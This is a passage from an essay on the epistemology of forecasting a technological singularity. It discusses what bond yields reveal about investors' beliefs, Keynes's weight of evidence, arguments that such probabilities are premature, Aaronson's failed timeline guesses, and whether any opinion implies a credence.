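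In a January 2023 blog post, Chow and colleagues put probabilities into a version of this model. They assumed a 15 percent chance that transformative AI, once it arrived, would kill everyone, and an 85 percent chance that it would raise growth to 30 percent a year. They calculated how much this prospect should add to the real interest rate on thirty-year loans.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
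|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45 percent by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13 |

The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever exceeded 5 percent. They concluded that investors put a very low probability on transformative AI arriving within ten years, and not an especially high one on its arrival within thirty to fifty. They did not think one could extract exact numbers. If the investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise.

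With no chance of transformative AI, their model gives a real interest rate of 2.8 percent, 1.2 points above the actual rate. They attribute this error to the model's simplicity and rely on the differences between scenarios rather than the level of rates. But the error is larger than the effect of a 20 percent chance by 2043, so the level of rates could not distinguish that chance from zero. At best, it could rule out the bottom rows of the table.

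Bond prices depend both on investors' credence in a singularity and on how much they expect a dollar to be worth after one. Investors pay less for future dollars that they expect to be worth less, so the low value of money after a singularity, which hides a person's credence in a bet, should help reveal it in the bond market. But a price alone doesn't separate the credence from the value. Suppose that the prospect of a singularity lowers today's price for a dollar paid in 2050 by 9 percent. Investors might be giving a probability of 9 percent to extinction, 10 percent to a future in which a dollar is worth a tenth as much, or 18 percent to one in which it is worth half as much.

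Chow and colleagues acknowledged that money might not lose value if AI kept bringing new things worth buying, or if people cared only about how much they had compared with others. Rates could also fall if AI made the future more uncertain, since people save more when they fear a bad outcome. The economist Caleb Maresca has obtained opposite results from two models. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumed that wealthier households would control more of the AI labor that replaced workers, and found that expecting this would raise interest rates substantially. In his later model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. If the later model is right, low rates do not rule out even the bottom rows.

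In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) have since tested how US government bond yields respond to the release of new models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases during which Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI moved closer. Andrews and Farboodi found no significant change around the other 13.

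This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule suggests. Under a simple model of that kind, each release lowered investors' expectations of growth or made them think extinction and unlimited abundance less likely. If the second explanation accounts for the whole effect, the 30 releases together lowered the yearly probability investors assign to such an extreme outcome by almost 3 percentage points. It would be strange for investors to conclude this from unexpectedly fast progress in AI, so Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go to shareholders, while bond buyers expect to become poorer and save more. Rich households may save much of what they gain, or faster growth may make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi think that investors do take transformative AI seriously, but that the data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

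The estimated effect on yields also depends on which AI models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Forecasts of the arrival of general AI shifted similarly around both kinds of release. If yields simply tracked investors' credence in a singularity, they should have moved in the same direction around both.

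The rise in real interest rates since 2020 is probably not a sign that investors have begun to believe in transformative AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, checked whether the rise happened when there was news about AI. They used four estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, which had risen by about one percentage point. Over the three-day periods around AI news, all four estimates fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. The rise must therefore have come at other times, though investors may have taken in the news about AI gradually between releases. Bond prices may well contain information about what investors expect from AI, but turning it into a probability requires assumptions about who will receive the gains and what money will be worth to them.

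### What the number leaves out

Even a credence measured without any of these distortions would not show how much evidence it rests on. John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one in which the proportions are unknown. He thought the probability of drawing a white ball was one half for both, but that the evidence for that figure had more weight when the proportions were known. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

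Scott Alexander made a similar comparison in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but drew a different lesson. He asked for the probability of heads for a fair coin, for a coin you suspect is biased without knowing toward which side, and for an unknown process, which could be a roulette wheel or a presidential election. Somebody has labeled one half of the process's outcomes "heads" and the other "tails," and you don't know which is which. He answers 50 percent each time, though you know almost everything relevant about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and does not have to describe how much anyone knows.

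The betting account supports him. Anyone who must buy or sell a $1 ticket on heads right now should consider 50 cents fair in all three cases. The difference appears once she can learn something first. Suppose that the suspect coin lands on one side 80 percent of the time. If she sees it land heads once, her credence that it favors heads rises to 0.8, and her credence in heads on the next toss becomes

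0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

With the fair coin it stays at 0.5. A chance to watch one toss before betting $1 at even odds is therefore worth 36 cents (0.68 − 0.32) with the suspect coin and nothing with the fair one. Two people who both say "20 percent" about a singularity can differ in the same way. One might move to 60 percent after reading one good paper, while the other has already read the relevant papers and would hardly move. The probability alone is enough to decide on an immediate bet, but not to decide whether to investigate before acting.

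Alexander accepts that the weight of evidence behind a probability matters, but thinks anyone who wants to know about it can ask. He argues that ordinary words leave it out too. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, though he has dozens of excellent studies behind the first answer and only general implausibility behind the second. A philosopher who has spent her life on the question of God's existence and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both honestly say "I'm not sure."

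Many listeners take a probability as a report of knowledge, whatever it strictly means. Alexander grants this and considers it their mistake, but they have some reason for it. Most of the percentages people hear come from weather forecasters, pollsters and doctors, who usually have data. Speakers also tend to choose a degree of precision that fits what they know. Alexander writes that anyone who put the probability of a Mars landing by 2050 at exactly 45.11782 percent "would sound like a loon." If listeners could learn nothing about a speaker's knowledge from a number, the extra digits would be harmless. He does cite studies in which very good forecasters' exact figures were more accurate than rounded ones, but that gives listeners another reason to take an exact figure as a sign of skill.

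Alexander's comparison with "no" has the same weakness. A doctor who says "no" to a worried parent implies that she has grounds for it. If she were only guessing, most people would say that she had misled the parent, even if she was right. And the advice to ask works only in conversation. Alexander defends quoting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent for a global catastrophe from AI, because people learn from it that a knowledgeable person takes the danger seriously, and they can read Bengio to find out why. But then they are judging the weight of the evidence by Bengio's reputation, not by the figure. Someone who sees the figure in a headline without his name, next to another unattributed figure that somebody made up that morning, cannot tell which one has evidence behind it.

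Alexander is therefore right that a person can sincerely say "20 percent" while knowing very little, and that her ignorance does not make the statement false. His critics are right that she may mislead people if she says only that. Some complaints about Nielsen's estimate may come from readers who take any percentage as a claim to knowledge. They will find one about the singularity presumptuous, even when its author is trying to describe how little anyone knows. Nielsen did more than most to prevent this by publishing the range for each step and his reasons for it. Someone with less space could say "20 percent, but I wouldn't be surprised to say 5 or 50 next year," which tells people roughly how much evidence she has.

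## The argument that a probability is premature

Someone who says "20 percent, but I may say 5 or 50 next year" admits that she knows little. People who make the prematurity claim think that she should not have given a number at all. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No set of past events is similar enough to a singularity to supply a frequency.
2. No accepted theory yields a probability for one.
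3. A singularity depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and nobody can foresee new knowledge without already having it.
4. Forecasters get no feedback on predictions this far ahead, so they cannot show that their judgment deserves trust.
5. Therefore, nobody should assert a probability for a singularity or rely on one.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make most of this argument about a related event, human extinction caused by AI. They think a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic only by pointing to past frequencies, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgment, and that all three fail for extinction. The premise about new knowledge comes from Karl Popper, and if he was right, better theories of technological progress will not help forecasters much.

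### Knight and Keynes on incalculable uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they cannot. A champagne producer doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no such figure, because no group of past decisions is similar enough to this one. He has to rely on what Knight called an estimate. Knight observed that a businessman also judges how likely his estimate is to be right, so he thought people could have degrees of confidence even under uncertainty.

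Keynes (1937) made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. A roulette player can calculate the odds without knowing where the ball will land. But for some other matters, Keynes wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever." His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years later, the social position of wealthy people in 1970, and the obsolescence of a new invention. A forecast of a singularity resembles the last example, but it concerns the obsolescence of human intelligence.

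Keynes thought that people have to act without waiting for better information, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. In his account, they treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies, assume that current prices and opinions sum up future prospects correctly, and copy the majority. These habits work until new fears or hopes suddenly disrupt them. If he was right, bond yields may reflect these habits more than investors' considered judgment of how likely transformative AI is.

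His example of a European war also shows the limits of his claim, because some opinions about a probability can be much better than others even when nobody can calculate it. Nobody in February 1937 could have calculated the probability of the war that began two and a half years later, but someone who put it at one in a thousand would have been ignoring the news reports of the time.

### The search for a reference class

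Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses are at one end, and car accidents are a little further along because an estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data. Political events are harder to forecast. In 2015, when people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. But Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, suggested that an exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

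Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than even these events are. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. In their view, none of these comparisons shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Robin Hanson is more optimistic about such comparisons. He has treated the arrival of farming and of industry as earlier singularities, because each made the economy grow far faster. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and has doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of that size would reduce the doubling time to three months. Yudkowsky objected that, despite the shared label, you can learn very little from the invention of farming about machines that improve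 their own design. He also suspected that people choose whichever set of past events supports what they already believe.

Even people who accept Hanson's reference class can get very different probabilities from it. Two jumps in roughly 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, or about a 2 percent chance per century. But it may be better to measure time by economic growth than by years. The farming era lasted for roughly ten doublings of the economy, and the economy has doubled about seven times since 1820. By this measure another jump is due later this century, which supports a probability well above half.

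This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise probability, but less so for someone asking whether one in a million is reasonable, because neither way of counting gives a figure anywhere near that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree and that no forecast has a single correct one. If so, a poor reference class is a reason for a wide range, but it doesn't show that the range must run from 0 to 1.

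### The missing theory

A good theory can supply a probability without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Scientists can combine these to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe.

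Forecasters have similarly tried to predict AI from computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by then, but nobody had human-level AI. Yudkowsky objects that the computing power needed depends on how much people know about building minds, and nobody knows the relationship between the two.

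Yudkowsky made the same objection to a more recent forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had extended a graph of AI progress and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. In a comment quoted by Portside, Yudkowsky replied that it was plausible only "because we are too ignorant to rule it out." Nobody knew how far up the graph a machine would have to be to do human-level research. The article asks why Aschenbrenner placed an automated AI researcher six orders of magnitude above GPT-4, rather than five, seven or ten.

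People have been extending such curves for a long time. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to propose, in 1904, that technological progress as a whole accelerates according to a law. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is still much more about how technology develops over long periods than about technical facts. Two engineers can therefore agree on everything known about current AI and still have very different expectations for 2100.

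One reply is that a probability never comes from theory alone. Suppose that an astronomer's model puts the probability of a giant impact this century at one in 100 million. She thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the model is wrong, and that the probability would then be one in 10,000. The possible error adds

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million, which is ten times the model's own figure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, and they take this as a reason to call forecasts of extinction from AI guesses. But the astronomer has to guess too. She has much better grounds for her guess, and that is a difference in the weight of the evidence. It does not follow that only she is entitled to a number.

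### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. He also argued that no scientific method can predict this growth, because anyone who could work out a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined a man in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done so. Similarly, a forecaster who could describe exactly how to build a superintelligent machine would already have made most of the discoveries she was trying to date.

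But people can often describe what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. MacIntyre's man could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, when nobody knew how to make one. Forecasters predicted when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved without having a proof. Fisher and Severini note that in 1983 Vinge considered the singularity inevitable, although he thought the process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted." Popper also allowed some predictions about society, such as that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

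His argument works better against dates. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, compares the search for AGI to repairing a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that lights up only if every bulb works. Suppose researchers had replaced 2,137 bad bulbs by the time they built the language model GPT-3. Some enthusiasts think only a couple of hundred bad ones remain, mostly to do with making models larger, but there could be 5,000 or more, in all sorts of places. Because the string stays dark until the last bad bulb is replaced, nobody can tell by looking at it how many are left.

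The comparison may be too pessimistic, because AI systems became useful long before anyone had solved every problem, and one general method may replace many bulbs at once. It also doesn't support forecasts of a long wait, because if nobody can foresee discoveries, nobody can foresee a long period without them. Someone who says that human-level AI is centuries away is claiming to know that many bulbs remain, or that the remaining ones are very hard to replace.

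The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies about things that nobody can yet know. He observes that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they did not consider them unlikely. They could not have listed the possible futures, let alone assigned a probability to each.

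A forecaster can partly handle an incomplete list of possible futures by leaving some probability for "something else," and she doesn't need a complete list to consider one event that people have already described. Her harder problem is not knowing what could get in the way. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson argued that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover some unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. In 2008 he could not say what might make uploading brains to computers look foolish in hindsight, but he did not take that as evidence that nothing would. His argument is a reason not to be nearly certain of a particular future, but it does not show that such a future has no probability.

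### Judgment without feedback

A forecaster who has no frequencies or theory to support a probability can still ask people to trust her record. A weather forecaster can build a record because she learns every day whether it rained, but someone who forecasts events in 2100 may not live to see the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. They would not take seriously a prediction that aliens will land within a year, even from someone with an excellent record on elections.

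Disagreement among forecasters makes the problem worse. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and successful general forecasters called superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks. The table shows their probabilities for human extinction due to AI by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

| Position within the group | AI experts | Superforecasters |
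|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25 percent | Close to zero |
| Median | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |
| 75th percentile | 12 percent | 1 percent |

An expert near the top of this range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid people for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with little use of quantitative models.

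They also argue that scores would not expose someone who exaggerates small probabilities. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never announces less than 1 percent. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the accurate one was 95 percent likely to have the better Brier score. The number is so large because the two differ only on very unlikely events, where the penalty for exaggeration is tiny.

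The trillion is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. That is still a lot of questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of error impossible to detect. The error is also more of a problem for forecasts of extinction than for forecasts of a singularity, to which many people give probabilities such as 20 or 50 percent.

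Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is to start from the published medians of the last tournament. The forecasts might then converge without becoming more accurate.

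Forecasters can get better feedback from a series of nearer-term questions on the same subject. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI milestones, and say that someone who has predicted several of them well is likely to predict others well. Depending on the definition, a singularity may be more like these milestones than like extinction. Whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over decades is an empirical question, with its own body of evidence.

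### From weak support to no number

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a much narrower conclusion than the one stated at the start of this section. They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, and they think companies may find such forecasts useful. They object to using them in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they cannot reasonably reject. A person may privately believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but a government needs a better reason than such a belief to ban the release of open AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and could stop applying, though they don't expect that soon.

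Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the essay that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this later. A reader asked how they can know which policies raise the risk if nobody knows enough to estimate it. They could answer that people sometimes know which of two quantities is larger without knowing the size of either. But they would need evidence for the comparison, and that would presumably include some of the evidence they have dismissed as too weak to support a probability.

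The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani rejects such numbers more generally. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he discusses a passage in which Toby Ord starts from the overall view of the expert community and arrives at about a 50 percent chance that within a century AI will outperform humans at almost every task. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001 percent. He argues that nobody learns anything from this exchange because each speaker has offered a number instead of an argument. Masrani uses Bayesian statistics in his own research and does not object to probabilities constrained by real or simulated data.

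Masrani is right that a bare number is a poor argument. But his invented expert has no reasons, while Ord at least refers to other people's views, and a critic can ask who holds those views and why. A number can also make an argument easier to criticize. If Ord had written only that such AI "may well" arrive, Masrani would have had more trouble saying what he disagreed with.

Masrani also denies that a rational person needs credences. In *The Credence Assumption*, he discusses a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox that people often cite to show that she does. Cox assumed that the strength of a belief is a single real number. He also assumed that a person's confidence that something is false depends only on her confidence that it is true, and that her confidence in "P and Q" depends only on her confidence in Q and in P given Q. It follows that her degrees of belief behave like probabilities,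 at least after a change of scale. Masrani rejects the first assumption, as he does in Dutch book arguments, and recommends proposing ideas and criticizing them instead of assigning them credences. But even if a person can rationally do without a number, it doesn't follow that someone else's number is premature.

Ben Landau-Taylor criticizes dates in particular. He summarized his essay *Against AGI Timelines* by saying that the history of technology shows "you can't time things like this." One reader mostly agreed but thought people could reasonably express their beliefs as probabilities even when they have little to go on. The reader argued that no forecast is the default, so people don't need special confidence to depart from one. Many people treat "not for a long time" as the default, but according to this reader, Landau-Taylor considers the arguments for long timelines as sketchy as those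 for short ones.

### Aaronson's centuries or millennia

Scott Aaronson's 2008 post *The Singularity Is Far* shows how easily a refusal to forecast can turn into a forecast. The main reason he gave for not worrying about a singularity was that nobody could answer "vastly easier prerequisite questions." He compared building human-level AI to the hardest problems in mathematics. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the greatest of their predecessors could not say how far away a proof was. Aaronson had learned to "hedge and equivocate" when asked how long such a problem would take.

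This is a good argument for giving no date. But he added that, if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia," though surprises were possible. The comparison with mathematics does not support such a long wait, because not knowing how far away human-level AI is gives us no reason to think it is very far away.

Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments. He thought that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was difficult and distant. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be fairly confident that there is no shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence that well. He argued that a problem always feels very hard to people who don't know the solution, however close they are to finding it. He said that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy looked fifty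 years away or impossible a hundred years before they were achieved, and still did five years before.

Yudkowsky wrote that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was useless for predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and that events depending on fundamental breakthroughs are very hard to time. So he agreed with Aaronson that nobody could calculate the date, but they disagreed about what to believe in the meantime.

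Hanson replied on his blog in *Aaronson on Singularity*. He agreed that hand-coded AI seemed very difficult and far off, but he expected people to get AI within about half a century by copying whole human brains into computers. He also thought that more study could substantially reduce people's ignorance, and that hardly any good academics studied the subject because most of them considered it too silly. If Hanson is right, some of the ignorance behind the claim that a probability is premature comes from a lack of study. But his own research did not give him a reliable answer either, since the systems that alarmed Aaronson years later were neural networks trained on text, not copies of brains.

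Yudkowsky and Aaronson returned to the question in a recorded conversation in 2009. Aaronson now suggested that human-level AI was "a few thousand years" away. He said AI researchers had once treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, and had since learned that they were competing with a billion years of evolution. Yudkowsky pointed out that modern science was only about 500 years old, so Aaronson was putting human-level AI several times further in the future than Galileo was in the past. Aaronson agreed but said his uncertainty was "in the exponent," meaning he did not know whether to think in hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of years.

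Yudkowsky replied that someone with that kind of uncertainty should expect the remaining work to take about as long as the work so far. One way to get this result is to assume that the present is a random moment in the whole effort. If the effort has lasted *t* years, the probability that it will need more than *s* further years is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

AI research was about 53 years old in 2009, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. The formula gives an even chance of success within another 53 years and a 5 percent chance of a wait longer than 1,000 years. Yudkowsky did not trust this formula either. He observed that if AI took another 50 years, someone who used the formula two days before it arrived would still predict a wait of a century.

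Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson felt the problem was extremely hard and, when asked for a number, chose one that sounded equally impressive. On this reading, "5,000 years" expressed difficulty rather than an estimate of time. Aaronson said that this was "basically correct." He had given the number "as a game," and was willing to use Bayesian methods only in areas he understood well enough to know what the possibilities were.

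Aaronson later wrote that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution," in a 2022 comment quoted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* The idea that AI would emerge when computers became powerful enough had once struck him as one of the stupidest he had ever heard, but he now thought it contained more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000. Yudkowsky had told him over dinner that he too had not foreseen the success of larger neural networks.

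In December 2023, Aaronson returned to the guess in *On being wrong about AI*, after people on Twitter ridiculed it. Even in hindsight, he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. The few people who did predict it, notably Kurzweil, had made other predictions so precise that he could not believe their method was sound. He had thought that "for all I know, it might take thousands of years" expressed radical uncertainty. He now believed he had been wrong to demand proof only from people who expected dramatic change. He concluded that ignorance does not justify acting as if everything will stay the same. People also criticize other skeptics for doing this.

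His experience supports part of the prematurity claim. He was a well-informed computer scientist who guessed at a date without good evidence, and he missed by centuries if he is now right that the singularity has already begun. He would have done better to say nothing, and in the 2023 post he considered making no more predictions. But his experience also shows how hard it is to say nothing, since he expressly declined to estimate and still used his sense of how far off the singularity was to help explain why he was working on other things.

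### When a probability would stop being premature

Calling a forecast "premature" implies that the right time for one will come, so critics who use the word should be able to say what would make a forecast timely. Otherwise their claim, like a forecast without a date, can't be shown to be wrong. If they require a true precedent, they will have to wait until after the first singularity. If their objection is that future discoveries can't be predicted, it weakens only as fewer discoveries remain to be made. These conditions may not be met until the singularity is too close for a forecast to be much use.

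A better theory and more feedback could come sooner. In 2011 Nielsen had almost nothing to measure when he considered whether human-level computers would improve themselves. Once AI does part of AI research, people can try to measure its share of the work. Forecasters can then predict how that share will change and find out within months whether they were right. That would weaken the premise that they get no feedback.

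The feedback helps only if the measure is relevant to a singularity. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96 percent probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers.

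Even a good measure would not supply the missing theory. Suppose that AI's share of a company's research rises from 5 to 20 percent in a year. If the share keeps growing by the same factor, it will reach 100 percent in about 14 more months. If it grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will take more than five years. If the last few tasks are much harder for AI than the rest, the share may never reach 100 percent. The two measurements are consistent with all three outcomes.

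Automating more of the research also need not speed it up much. If machines did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. A forecaster would therefore need to know both how much of the work machines have taken over and how long the rest takes people.

To meet the objection, a theory would have to connect such measurements with what machines can do. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that nobody understood deep learning, the training of large neural networks, well enough to predict which abilities would emerge at which scale, and that progress had come almost entirely from trying things out. So even if we correctly forecast how large future models will be, we would not know what they will be able to do. Yudkowsky made the same criticism of Aschenbrenner's graph.

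Popper's concern is harder to test. Researchers could hide a recent discovery from an AI system and see whether the system makes it independently. This is MacIntyre's problem in a practical form, because the test requires an idea that its designers have and the system lacks. The test can measure how well AI rediscovers what people know, but nobody can list the discoveries that haven't been made and check how many of them AI could make. AI did help to find a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a week beforehand forecasters were still off by about nine years.

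Good measurements of AI's part in its own development would make it harder to claim that forecasters have nothing to learn from. They would also provide small examples of AI speeding up, or failing to speed up, AI research, and these resemble a singularity more closely than farming or steam engines do. But they would do little to supply the missing theory or make discoveries more predictable. Someone who called Nielsen's probabilities premature in 2011 could therefore later accept a rough probability for the next five years without contradiction, while still refusing to give one for the next hundred.

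## The argument that any opinion implies a probability

Nielsen told his critic that anyone who calls the idea of a singularity in the next hundred years nonsense, or says she doubts it, has already implied a probability. If he was right, she is making a forecast even if she refuses to give a number.

Hanson had pressed Dan Clemmensen on a similar point in July 1998. Clemmensen had written to a mailing list that it was impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might choose to do, so long as the laws of physics allowed it. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: The Singularity* that this "seems clearly false" if taken literally, and asked what Clemmensen meant. His message was a few lines long and gave no argument, but one is easy to supply. Clemmensen presumably thought that a superintelligence was more likely to use a lot of energy than to carve his name into the Moon. If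 so, he could make at least some judgments about what it would probably do.

It takes several more steps to get from such comparisons to a number:

1. Someone who gives an opinion on whether a singularity will happen is more confident in one answer than in the other.
2. She can also compare her confidence in a singularity with her confidence in anything else, such as a series of coin tosses, and if she is rational, all these comparisons form one consistent ordering.
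3. Numbers that obey the rules of probability can represent such an ordering.
4. Therefore, she has a probability for a singularity, whether or not she admits it.

Nielsen did not put the argument in this form, and he does not need its full conclusion. To show that a skeptic assigns a very low probability, he needs only an upper limit on that probability.

### From an opinion to a comparison

The easiest way to connect opinions with probabilities is to treat belief as confidence above some threshold. If the threshold is 90 percent, someone who believes there will be no singularity gives it a probability below 10 percent.

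Lotteries cause trouble for this view. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win. Anyone who knows this is 99.9 percent confident that any given ticket will lose. If confidence above 90 percent is belief, that person believes of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Some philosophers accept this and conclude that a person can reasonably hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Others conclude that belief requires more than high confidence. They can point out that many people won't flatly say "this ticket will lose" before the draw, but will say "the museum is closed on Mondays" after reading it on a website that is wrong more than one time in 1,000.

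The lottery example shows at most that a high probability is not enough for belief. It does not refute Nielsen, who argues from belief to probability. But a belief may limit the speaker's probability less tightly than the speaker's tone suggests. A man can sincerely believe that nobody will steal his car this year and still insure it against theft, which makes sense only if he gives theft some probability.

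When a question has more than two possible answers, people can hold an opinion that they consider more likely wrong than right. Someone who gives Juno a 40 percent chance of winning a race and three other horses 20 percent each may say "I think Juno will win." "I think the singularity will come in the 2040s" may likewise mean only that the 2040s are likelier than any other decade. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, where it would be odd to say "I think it won't happen" while considering it more likely than not.

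A skeptic may also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. Suppose a man says that the coin under a cup shows heads because he read it in his horoscope. His neighbor can call that nonsense and still consider heads as likely as tails, because dismissing his reason leaves her with the probability she had without it. That probability is one half for the coin, but it would be almost zero if he had predicted that a meteorite would hit the house on Friday. Similarly, someone who calls Kurzweil's curves nonsense is left with the probability she would have assigned to a singularity if nobody had ever drawn them.

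### What one choice reveals

Because words are ambiguous, defenders of the argument often infer probabilities from people's choices. In an instant-messenger conversation that he published in December 2006, Yudkowsky discussed a tree that neither he nor the other person had seen, and guessed that it had between 10 and 1,000 apples. He then said he would accept a bet of a million dollars against one dollar on whether it had fewer than 20, and concluded that he had given that possibility a significant probability, whether he admitted it or not.

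His wording leaves the sides of the bet unclear, but his conclusion makes sense only if he would win the million when there were fewer than 20 apples. If *p* is his credence in that, and he cares equally about every dollar, the bet favors him when

*p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,

which is true of any *p* above about one in a million. By accepting, he shows that his probability is not zero, but not that it is significant. Someone who put it at one in 10,000 would accept just as gladly. To narrow it down, somebody would have to offer him bets at many different odds, and he would have to be willing to take one side or the other every time.

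In *Seq Rerun: “I don’t know”*, a later discussion of the conversation, one commenter objected that Yudkowsky had missed the possibility of a tree with no apples. Taken literally, his guess of 10 to 1,000 gave that possibility a probability of zero, though he was presumably not certain that the tree had apples. An offhand number can therefore be as poor a guide to someone's credences as a word.

Everyday choices reveal probabilities in the same limited way as bets. Suppose someone declines a precaution that would cost her 1 unit of whatever she values and might save her from a loss of 1,000. Let *p* be her credence that the loss will occur without the precaution, and *e* the chance that the precaution would then prevent it. The precaution is worth 1,000 × *p* × *e* to her. If she declines because it is not worth its cost, then

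*p* < 0.001 / *e*.

| How often she thinks the precaution works | What her refusal implies about the loss |
|---|---|
| Always | Probability below 0.001 |
| One time in 10 | Probability below 0.01 |
| One time in 100 | Probability below 0.1 |
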